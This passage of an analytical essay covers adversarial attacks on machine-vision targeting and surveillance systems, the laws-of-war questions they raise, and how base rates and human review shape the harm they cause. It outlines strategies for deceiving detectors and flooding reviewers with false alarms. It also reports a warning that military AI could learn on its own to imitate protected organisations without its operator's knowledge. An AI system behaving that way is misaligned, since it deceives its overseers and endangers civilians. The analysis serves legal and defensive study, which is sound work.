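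Russia's use of dazzle camouflage on trucks is the clearest public example of an army changing the appearance of its vehicles to defeat machine vision. It is a crude hiding attack, since nobody has shown that the Russians computed the pattern against any model. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explains that the painted trucks no longer resemble the images used to train the software. He expects any design to work only briefly, until the other side retrains its software. UNITED24 Media's *Russia revives WWI dazzle camouflage to evade Ukrainian AI drones* cites a report that paint would not affect thermal cameras. None of these accounts measures how many trucks the stripes saved.

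Retraining the software to recognise striped trucks could put other people at risk. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, explains that recognition software learns to associate markings and colours with military vehicles. If it learned to associate stripes with Russian trucks, it might become more likely to mistake a striped civilian lorry for one, and the drones search for targets on roads that civilians also use. Nobody has reported such a mistake, but an attacker who knew about the association could exploit it by painting stripes on someone else's vehicle.

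Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for image-recognition models to identify an aircraft.

Russia and Ukraine both use decoys as false targets. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. These decoys fooled drone operators, so they are weak evidence about detection software. But they show that in war a false target can draw real fire, and endanger anyone nearby, without any computed pattern.

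Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an adversarial pattern made a deployed system target a person. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because armies rarely publish their targeting errors, and investigators who didn't recover the pattern might blame ordinary software failure. The lack of documented cases does suggest that such attacks are uncommon. An enemy who wants to draw fire already has simpler methods, such as a wooden decoy launcher or a swapped SIM card.

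### False targets without an attacker

Even without an attacker, targeting systems have repeatedly contributed to people firing on the wrong target. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for that classification were too broad and that the transponder that identifies the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. Ten days later, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

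Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members ejected. The Navy published its investigation a year later. In March 2026, according to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived.

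In both Patriot shootdowns and on the Gettysburg, the aircraft were mistaken for missiles. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards it has very little time to check and no reason to think that anyone is on board. An attacker might therefore get an aircraft shot down by making it look like a missile instead of an enemy fighter, which would also leave the crew less time to doubt the identification.

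A wrong label can also cause harm after someone has corrected it. In October 2025, AI software monitoring the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old before finding that he was unarmed.

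A system can be dangerous because of how it handles a changing label. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, write that the software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software couldn't predict that she was about to cross the car's path. It also assumed that objects labelled "other" were stationary. A hiding attack that only made the label keep changing could have had the same effect on this system, even if the sensors detected the person throughout.

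The deadliest recent case was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, image recognition may have had little to do with the deaths. The strike may have hit the building it was meant to hit, in which case a more accurate detector would not have prevented them.

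## Who is responsible when an attacker turns a system on civilians?

In a fictional case by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, an army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for an enemy soldier. Alpha's opponent, Beta, smuggles in turtle figurines printed with a pattern that makes the guns recognise them as rifles. A vendor hands out the figurines one morning, and the guns shoot dozens of people carrying them home from the market. The press coverage forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. Weeks later, its investigators find out what Beta did.

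The Lieber Institute article that tells this story builds on a real case in which a classifier labelled a turtle "rifle". Each army could call the other the attacker, because Alpha's guns fired every shot but Beta chose the victims. Kwik worries less about punishment afterwards than about the risk that neither army will think it is carrying out an attack, and so neither will take the steps that the law requires of attackers to protect civilians. Because the word "attacker" is in dispute, Kwik calls the party that makes the pattern the adversary and the party that operates the system the deployer.

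### What counts as an attack

Kwik analyses such cases under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. Some of its rules cover every military operation, while others apply only to the party that is attacking.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Tell civilians from fighters, and direct operations only against military targets | Both sides |
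| Constant care | Take care to spare civilians throughout any military operation | Both sides |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The attacker |
| Precautions in attack | Verify targets, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | The attacker |
| Precautions against the effects of attacks | Protect civilians under one's own control, as far as feasible | Both sides |
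| Perfidy | Don't kill, injure or capture enemies by falsely making them believe that the law protects someone | Both sides |

Beta's obligations therefore depend partly on whether handing out the turtles was an attack. If it wasn't, Beta did not have to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain. It still had to respect distinction and constant care, and Kwik thinks these rules alone forbid a pattern that will obviously make a gun start shooting people in a crowded street.

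The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A plastic turtle isn't violent, but lawyers had already faced this problem with cyber operations, since computer code isn't violent either. *Scenario 27*, in which the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE analyses the law on hijacked missiles, reports wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Several states, including the United States, Norway and Switzerland, count foreseeable indirect harm too. One national position in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* counts disabling a military air traffic control system as an attack when loss of life is foreseeable. If that is right, jamming the identification signals of friendly aircraft could also be an attack, provided the jammer could foresee that the enemy's own missile batteries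 would shoot them down.

### Five strategies

Kwik applies this reasoning to patterns, objects and corrupted training data, and sorts them into five strategies according to what the adversary wanted and what it could foresee.

| Strategy | What the adversary wants | Is the adversary attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system fires on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The system fires on civilians | Yes |
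| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything else | Yes, if harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | The system misses the adversary's forces | Normally no |
| Random drop | The system becomes less accurate in any way | Yes, if harm was reasonably foreseeable |

In the first two strategies, the adversary intends violence, which is enough to make the act an attack. In the turtle case, a civilian false positive, Beta broke the ban on making civilians the object of attack, and those responsible might be guilty of a war crime. Making Alpha's guns fire on Alpha's own soldiers would be lawful in itself, since soldiers are legitimate targets. But Beta would then have an attacker's duties, such as estimating the harm to civilians and, where possible, triggering the error only when few of them are nearby.

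An adversary using the agnostic strategy has no particular victim in mind. Kwik's example is Britain's use of false intelligence in the Second World War, which led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted the bombs to miss their real targets, not to destroy homes. Kwik argues that indifference is no excuse if the adversary could foresee that someone would be hurt. A pattern that makes drones detect tanks that aren't there might therefore count as an attack in a city but not in an empty field.

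Foreseeability also determines whether an adversary counts as the attacker when they make a system less accurate without choosing whom it will hit. Kwik imagines a weapon that protects convoys from ambushes by firing at people. An adversary who makes it less accurate in a city can expect it to shoot civilians, even without knowing whom or when. But if an adversary corrupts a model's training so that it fires more readily, and the deployer won't use it until next month, Kwik thinks the harm is too remote for the adversary to be the attacker, because it depends on where and how the deployer chooses to use the system.

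Hiding people from a system normally isn't an attack because it makes the system less violent. Some lawyers would count serious interference with the enemy's military operations as an attack, but Kwik notes that this would change little, since hiding soldiers puts few civilians at risk. If the adversary instead hid civilians from a weapon that holds fire when it detects them, the error would technically still be a false negative, but the weapon might kill them. The foreseeability test would presumably make that an attack too.

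### What the deployer still has to do

Even if Beta is the attacker, Alpha is still responsible for its guns. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other side from its duties to civilians. Kwik compares this with human shields. When an enemy hides behind civilians, the other side can't fire anyway and blame the enemy for excessive casualties. A deployer must make its systems reasonably resistant to deception, monitor them and intervene when they endanger civilians. In the story, Alpha would have to explain why its guns were able to shoot dozens of people before they stopped.

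Kwik limits these duties to attacks the deployer could foresee and identify. Alpha might be excused for missing an invisible pattern on the first turtle. That excuse is weaker for an army that knew of published research on such patterns and never tested its guns against them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, puts more of the burden on deployers. Its *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2025) argues that the people using a weapon must comply with the law, whatever the software does. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, in the whole area and for the whole time it operates. That is much harder when an enemy can alter what the sensors detect. On a strict reading, a deployer who can't put limits on the effects of such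 deception shouldn't activate the weapon near civilians.

No treaty explicitly requires states to protect weapons against deception, but there is some support for such a duty. Under one of the guiding principles adopted in 2019 by a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including cyber-security against hacking or "data spoofing". The principle is not binding, and states need only consider the safeguards. It is unclear whether spoofing includes a doctored object in front of an ordinary camera, or only false data sent into the system. CCDCOE goes further, arguing that the duty to take feasible precautions should include securing a missile's controls against intruders, but concedes that no state has explicitly endorsed this.

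CCDCOE also raises a problem of causation. In one of its scenarios, a state aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood because of careless intelligence work, and the enemy then hacks the missile and steers it elsewhere in the neighbourhood. The first state may escape responsibility for failing to take precautions, because its mistake didn't cause the deaths. Alpha couldn't easily use this argument, because the turtles relied on a weakness in the guns, and any failure to look for that weakness would have contributed directly to the deaths.

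Alpha and Beta would each be responsible for what their own armies do. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, explains that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, with or without AI. Responsibility is less clear if the adversary is an armed group with a foreign sponsor, which is plausible because a tactic like Beta's requires little more than a 3D printer and a skilled team. The International Court of Justice holds a sponsor responsible only if it directed or enforced the violations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found overall control of the group sufficient, such as helping to plan or coordinate its operations. Zigane thinks the second test suits AI better, because it is hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

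### Taking over a weapon or merely deflecting it

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of parts of the law of war by an international group of experts, takes a narrower view of when responsibility moves to the adversary. Under the Manual, a hacker who interferes with a weapon without taking full control assumes an attacker's responsibility by choosing the target, or by intending the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the hacker could foresee that the weapon would become indiscriminate but did not intend it, the deployer remains the attacker, though the hacker may have breached the duties of constant care and precaution. If the two sides are fighting over control when the weapon crashes, the Manual accepts that it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

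William Boothby, a specialist in the law of weapons, uses the term "parry" for interference that merely deflects violence from its intended target. He would not give the deflecting party an attacker's duties, because it isn't using the weapon as its own.

In an invented example, Beta's trucks carry a pattern that makes Alpha's drones falsely detect tanks in a nearby town. Beta knows this but doesn't mind what the drones hit. For Boothby, this looks like a parry. Under the Oslo Manual, Alpha remains the attacker and Beta has probably broken the duty of constant care. For Kwik, Beta is attacking and must decide whether saving the trucks justifies the expected deaths in the town.

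Kwik goes further because people often can't see these patterns, while the adversary knows they are there. If the duties stay with the deployer, and even a careful deployer can't detect the deception before the weapon fires, nobody can carry out those duties in time.

But the adversary may not know much else, such as when the drones will fly or how many people will be in the town, so a proportionality assessment may be mostly guesswork. Kwik agrees with Boothby when the consequences are very indeterminate. Their disagreement is therefore about adversaries who can foresee fairly specific harm but don't want it.

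Kwik's argument is also hard to limit to AI. Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers drew cruise missiles, and anyone who put one next to a block of flats could foresee the danger to the residents. The law has traditionally treated decoys as lawful tricks and attributed the resulting strike to whoever fired. A good decoy also fools human observers, so Kwik's reason for shifting responsibility would apply to it too.

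CCDCOE partly supports Kwik, because it denies that an attack requires a motive to cause harm. In its view, a state that hacks an incoming missile and sends it into an enemy neighbourhood is carrying out a new attack, even if it only wanted to protect its own civilians. But CCDCOE also holds that an attack must be "against the adversary", so a state that redirects a missile onto people under its own control isn't carrying out an attack, though it may violate their right to life under human rights law.

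That reading would exclude Britain's wartime deception from Kwik's category, since the bombs fell on British homes. The category would still include the turtles, because Alpha controlled the town. If Beta had instead given turtles to people in a town Beta controlled, so that Alpha's drones killed them, then under this reading Beta's act would not be an attack. Human rights law would still protect the victims, but the detailed rules on attacks would not apply to Beta.

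All these positions depend on what the adversary wanted or knew, which Boothby admits will be hard to establish. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique. A hidden trigger that makes a weapon fire on a chosen target at a chosen moment leaves little doubt about intent. The deployer is probably the only party that can examine its system afterwards, so it needs to keep good records. But the adversary can remove an adversarial pattern as soon as it has worked. Kwik therefore expects the framework to be most useful to armies that want to obey the law and need to know which rules apply to them.

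### Soldiers the system takes for medics

Suppose Beta gives its soldiers sunglasses that make Alpha's autonomous tank label them as ICRC staff, so that it holds fire. Pretending to have protected status in order to kill is the classic form of perfidy. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, explains that the offence involves gaining an enemy's confidence with the intent to betray it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives examples that include feigning injury and feigning civilian status. But Beta's soldiers don't gain any person's confidence by wearing the sunglasses, and they still look like soldiers to any human.

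In 2024, Kwik preferred the view that perfidy requires a human victim of the deception, because a machine only follows its programming. The case for perfidy would be stronger if the false label led a human operator to cancel a strike.

Two years later, Kwik reached a different conclusion with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine uncrewed vehicles that broadcast humanitarian codes. An enemy system classifies them as a medical convoy and holds fire, and the vehicles then launch drones that kill the defenders. The three lawyers argue that a system "relies" on a protected signal, in the legally relevant sense, if the signal makes it hold back as the law requires.

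Those who think the ban on perfidy covers deceiving machines argue mainly that allowing such deception would put armies that follow the law at a disadvantage. The more reliably an army's systems spare ambulances, the more an enemy gains by imitating one. Armies would then have a reason to build systems that ignore the signs of protection, which would endanger real ambulances. This is a strong argument about the purpose of the rule, but it stretches the text, which refers to leading an adversary to "believe" something.

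Even on this reading, perfidy requires killing, injuring or capturing someone. Beta's soldiers would not commit it if they used the sunglasses only to walk up to an uncrewed tank and destroy it.

It also requires intent, and Beta may not know which label its sunglasses produce. An adversary usually has no access to the enemy's system and can observe only that it didn't shoot. Kwik thinks intent is easier to establish when the adversary deliberately sought a protected label than when any label except "soldier" would do. If investigators obtained the code Beta used to make the pattern, it could help establish intent by showing whether the program was written to raise the score for "medic" or to lower the score for "soldier".

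Software might also adopt this trick without anyone choosing it. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* warns that AI defending a military network could start imitating protected organisations without its operator's knowledge. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.) The argument about deliberate perfidy doesn't settle such cases, because no human intends to betray anyone.

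### Civilians who aren't there

An adversary can also protect a military target with imaginary civilians, as in the earlier example of the cancelled strike. Using real civilians to protect a target is human shielding, which the law forbids. Kwik's first instinct is that inventing civilians is lawful because it puts no real person in danger, though there are arguments on both sides. Kwik compares it to spreading a false rumour that civilians live next to an arms depot.

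A deployer that has called off several strikes because its system detected civilians who weren't there may later raise its confidence threshold for detecting civilians, or start ignoring the warnings, and then kill real ones. Imitation ambulances create the same problem, but the rule on perfidy may not help here, since the adversary has only protected a building and has not betrayed anyone's trust in order to kill. Kwik's foreseeability test may not help either, because the harm depends on the deployer's later choices, as with the model that the deployer won't use until next month.

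### The talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons instructed a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

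Some of the proposed limits would prevent the massacre in Kwik's scenario without anyone having to decide who the attacker was. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict, and says weapons controlled by machine learning are likely to be in the second group. Either ban would rule out Alpha's sentry guns. The ICRC also wants to keep other autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present, which would leave an adversary fewer people to turn them against.

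Those limits apply to the deployer. A ban on sentry guns would not cover an adversary who disguises a bus as a military vehicle so that a weapon that is still legal fires on it. States would still need to decide whether disguising the bus is an attack. The experts also have to recommend whether their text should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

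## Which error does more harm, and does human review change the answer?

Before an army switches on a sentry gun near a town, someone has to choose the confidence threshold at which it fires. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed targets but more false ones, so the choice depends on which error does more harm, and that varies greatly from one use to another.

| Use | Result of a miss | Result of a false positive | Usually worse |
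|---|---|---|---|
| Access gate | An authorised person has to try again or call a guard | An intruder gets in | False positive |
| Police watch list | A wanted person walks past | Police stop or arrest an innocent person | Depends on the list and on what police do |
| Car | The car hits someone | The car brakes for nothing | Miss |
| Gun-detecting camera | Nobody gets an early warning of a gunman | Armed police confront an unarmed person | Miss, though false positives may be far more common |
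| Offensive weapon | The target escapes, perhaps only for now | The weapon kills someone it should have spared | False positive |
| Missile defence | A missile hits a ship or a city | The battery shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft | Neither is cheap |

The access gate differs from the other systems because its "targets" are the people it should admit, so a false positive there means it has identified a non-employee as an employee.

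The ranking can also change within a row. A miss matters more if the watch list contains suspected murderers than if it contains people with unpaid fines. A car that brakes for nothing annoys its passengers at 20 mph but could kill them on a motorway.

In missile defence, both holding fire and firing by mistake can be deadly. In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate USS Stark held fire as an Iraqi jet approached in the Persian Gulf, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

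### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose $p$ is the probability that a detected object is a real target, $C_{FP}$ is the cost of acting on a false target and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Not acting is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the better choice when

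$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. Elkan explains that the best action may be to treat the less likely possibility as true. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

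Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If killing a bystander is 99 times as bad as letting a soldier escape, a weapon should fire only when $p$ is above 99%. If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake whenever $p$ is above 1%. (Both ratios are invented.)

The rule also explains why missile defence is so hard. A system that follows it is worst off when $p$ is exactly at the threshold, where either choice has an expected cost of

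$$\frac{C_{FP}\,C_{FN}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the decision-maker picks the option with less expected harm, the most harm uncertainty can be expected to cause is always less than the harm of the less serious error. If needless braking does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 99, the maximum is 0.99, or about one needless stop. If a ship's crew must choose between possibly shooting down 300 passengers and possibly losing 300 sailors, the maximum is 150 expected deaths, whichever they choose.

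The best threshold for a watch-list camera depends on how much worse it is to miss a wanted man than to catch him. People sometimes argue that a miss does no harm, since he would also have walked past if there had been no camera. That is a fair point about whether the camera makes anyone worse off, but it doesn't change the best threshold, because Elkan shows that adding the same amount to the harm of every outcome leaves the best decisions unchanged.

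### From a score to a probability

The rule needs a true probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Even a model whose scores were accurate on its training data will give misleading scores if real targets are much rarer where it operates. Elkan gives a correction for this. If $b$ is the share of real targets in the original data and $b'$ is their share in the new place, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

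$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-b')}$$

Suppose that half the training examples were real targets, but only one in 10,000 people at the station is a target. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of about 1% that the person is a target. A guard who sees "99%" on the screen and thinks the person is almost certainly a target is wrong, even if nobody has attacked the system.

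Police trials show how much the number of targets matters. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year, and its annual report gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or ten alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force made 962 arrests with the cameras in the year to September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but it is about what the Metropolitan Police's rate would predict. The station cameras could therefore have been as accurate as the Metropolitan Police's,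 even though their only alert was false.

Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months and reported nine incorrect alerts, which they describe as an error rate of 0.00065%. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that a civil liberties group disputes that calculation. The rate is correct as a share of all faces scanned, but EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) reports only 292 alerts. If the nine are among them, about 3% of alerts were wrong, which is the more useful figure for an officer deciding how to treat someone the system has flagged.

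### An attack on a station

Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station and ten of them are on the watch list. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The system detects 80% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It raises eight correct alarms and about ten false ones, so about 44% of alarms are correct.

An attacker then gives 500 ordinary travellers an item whose pattern makes the system flag its wearer 60% of the time. That adds 300 false alarms, for a total of about 310, so only 2.5% of alarms are now correct.

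A more accurate system would hardly help against the attack. If the false alert rate were Western Australia's instead of 0.01%, 92% of alarms would be correct without the attack, but 2.6% would be correct with it.

The decision rule fails here because the attack makes $p$ wrong. Elkan's correction allows for targets becoming rarer or more common, but assumes that individual targets and non-targets produce the same scores as before. The attacker breaks that assumption by changing what some non-targets look like. An operator who relies on last month's records will still believe that an alarm has a 44% chance of being correct.

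Acting only on very high scores doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can produce those too. The methods in earlier sections raise the score for a chosen output step by step, and an attacker who knows the model can continue until it is close to 1. A higher threshold may then remove real targets, whose scores nobody has raised, while keeping the false ones. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts detection of wanted people to 60% and ordinary false alarms to one, but the pattern still works as well as before. The system then raises six correct alarms and 301 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

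### The number of people an attack can reach

A perfect hiding attack at this station would add only eight misses, because there are ten wanted people and the system already misses two of them. A false-positive attack could in principle turn all 99,990 other people into false targets. In general, a hiding attack can't cause more misses than there are targets, while a false-positive attack could affect as many people as there are bystanders.

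In this example, 300 extra false alarms do more harm than eight extra misses unless a miss is more than 37.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems implausible for a weapon that fires without human approval, since a false alarm may lead to a death. It could easily be true for a camera whose false alarms lead only to a short conversation.

This argument is based only on the number of errors, not on how much harm each one does, and a single missed bomber may kill more people than 300 mistaken stops would harm. It also works only where targets are rare. On a front line where nearly everyone is a soldier, there may be more soldiers who could be hidden from the system than bystanders who could be wrongly targeted. For a car's pedestrian detector, every pedestrian is a target, so there are as many possible misses as people on the street.

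An attacker must also get the pattern to the bystanders. None of the experiments described earlier made even one unwitting person match a watch-list entry, so using 500 assumes a very capable attacker. False targets that don't involve a real person are easier to produce in large numbers, since a projector can show a figure as often as its operator likes.

### Adding a reviewer

Many deployers have a person check each alarm before anyone acts on it. Suppose the reviewer at the station rejects 95% of false alarms and approves 95% of correct ones, which would be an excellent record.

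| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms approved | False alarms approved | Share of approved alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Pattern on 500 bystanders | 8 | 310 | 7.6 | 15.5 | 67% |
| All ten targets hidden | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

Without an attack, review works very well, and 6% of the people the reviewer approves for action are innocent. With the pattern in use, that share rises to about two thirds. To bring it back to 6%, the reviewer would have to reject about 99.8% of false alarms.

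Human review doesn't catch misses, because the reviewer never sees the people the system didn't flag. Zhang and colleagues describe a military scenario in which people likewise review only positive detections, and they say that discovering an attack may depend on luck and how often someone makes spot checks. Reviewing a random sample of people the system didn't flag would help, but with ten targets among 100,000 people the reviewer would need a very large sample to find even one.

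Human review can therefore change which attack is worse. If we count only the actions the reviewer approves, the false-positive attack adds 15 wrong actions, while perfect hiding removes 7.6 correct ones. With review, hiding is the more harmful attack if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a false positive. Without review, a miss would have to do more than 37.5 times as much harm. This depends on the reviewer being as good as I have assumed, and on review happening before any harm is done.

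### How good are reviewers?

People who work with automated advice can rely on it more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or start ignoring alarms after too many false ones (alarm fatigue). An attacker could use automation bias to get a single false target approved, or alarm fatigue to get a real one dismissed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use advice on a task much like the one the crew of the Vincennes faced. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

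Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That probably understates how often they deferred to advice that disagreed with them, since in many rounds the advice must have matched their first answer. When the advice came from an AI, those least familiar with AI switched 19% of the time. The rate rose to 29% as familiarity increased, then fell to 22% among the most familiar. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make a reviewer more likely to defer to it.

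The participants were members of the public, not trained crews. On average they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The switching rate also counts switches after both good and bad advice, so it measures how much people defer, not how often deferring led them into error.

A high score may also make reviewers check less carefully. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but gave its predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy in that study was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to send uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. This makes sense when nobody is trying to deceive the system. At the station, it would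 let an attacker who can produce a score near 1 ensure that no person ever looked at the false target.

Comparing faces is difficult even for people who do it for a living. In a 2015 experiment, David White and colleagues asked people to find a particular person in candidate lists from face recognition software. Students made errors on more than half the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software daily at work did no better, though specialist examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher. A 95% success rate is therefore optimistic for this kind of review.

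Reviewers also miss a larger share of real targets when these are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The attack on the station reduces the share of correct alarms from 44% to 2.5%. If this made the reviewer reject 30% of correct alarms instead of 5%, the reviewer would confirm only 5.6 of the eight wanted people on average.

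The reviewer's workload also grows. If each check takes two minutes, the reviewer needs 36 minutes for 18 alarms and more than ten hours for 318. Zhang and colleagues expect an enemy to use false positives to waste the other side's manpower until it has to ignore the AI system.

### What the reviewer can find out

Reports from police forces suggest that review works much better when the reviewer can get information the software didn't have. During live scanning, an officer stands near the person and can ask for a name or an identity document. None of the nine false alerts in Western Australia led to an arrest, though officers interacted with the person flagged each time. The Metropolitan Police also reported no arrests from its ten false alerts. Eight of those ten involved black people, which the force attributed to the very small sample.

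Searches after a crime are different because the investigator may have little more than the same blurred picture. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and needs further enquiries before officers act on it. Others made too few enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In Jacksonville, Florida, police arrested innocent people after treating candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, 2026).

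How much human review helps also depends on the type of attack. A reviewer who sees a picture of an umbrella labeled "rifle" will probably notice the mistake. A realistic mask is much harder to catch, because it looks to the reviewer like the person it imitates. A careful reviewer might reject far more than 95% of the false alarms caused by a pattern that affects only software, but very few of those caused by a good mask.

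Review can also fail when the deployer's procedures treat the machine's answer as the default. Horowitz and Kahn say such a practice contributed to the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare Army and Navy air defence, aviation accidents and Tesla's Autopilot. They argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes, so adding a person to approve decisions isn't enough by itself.

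### The case for guarding against misses first

The strongest argument that misses do more harm is that many more people want to hide than want to cause false alarms. All ten wanted people at the station have a reason to avoid the cameras every day, but few people have any reason to make a camera flag 500 strangers. If all ten hid successfully every day for a year, the system would miss them 2,920 more times than usual, while a false-positive attack lasting one day would add 300 false alarms. Armies also have a constant reason to hide their vehicles, and Russia's striped trucks suggest they are already trying to hide them from software.

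This is a good reason to expect more hiding attacks, and for a watch list with careful officers it may be enough to answer the question. It is less persuasive for weapons, because an enemy may have strong reasons to make a weapon fire on civilians, as in Kwik's story of the turtles, and one success could do irreparable harm.

Missed threats also kill people, as on the Stark, and measures against false alarms can make misses more dangerous. The best-known example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

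Uber's software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that the car would make extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that weren't there. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

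When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the crash. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

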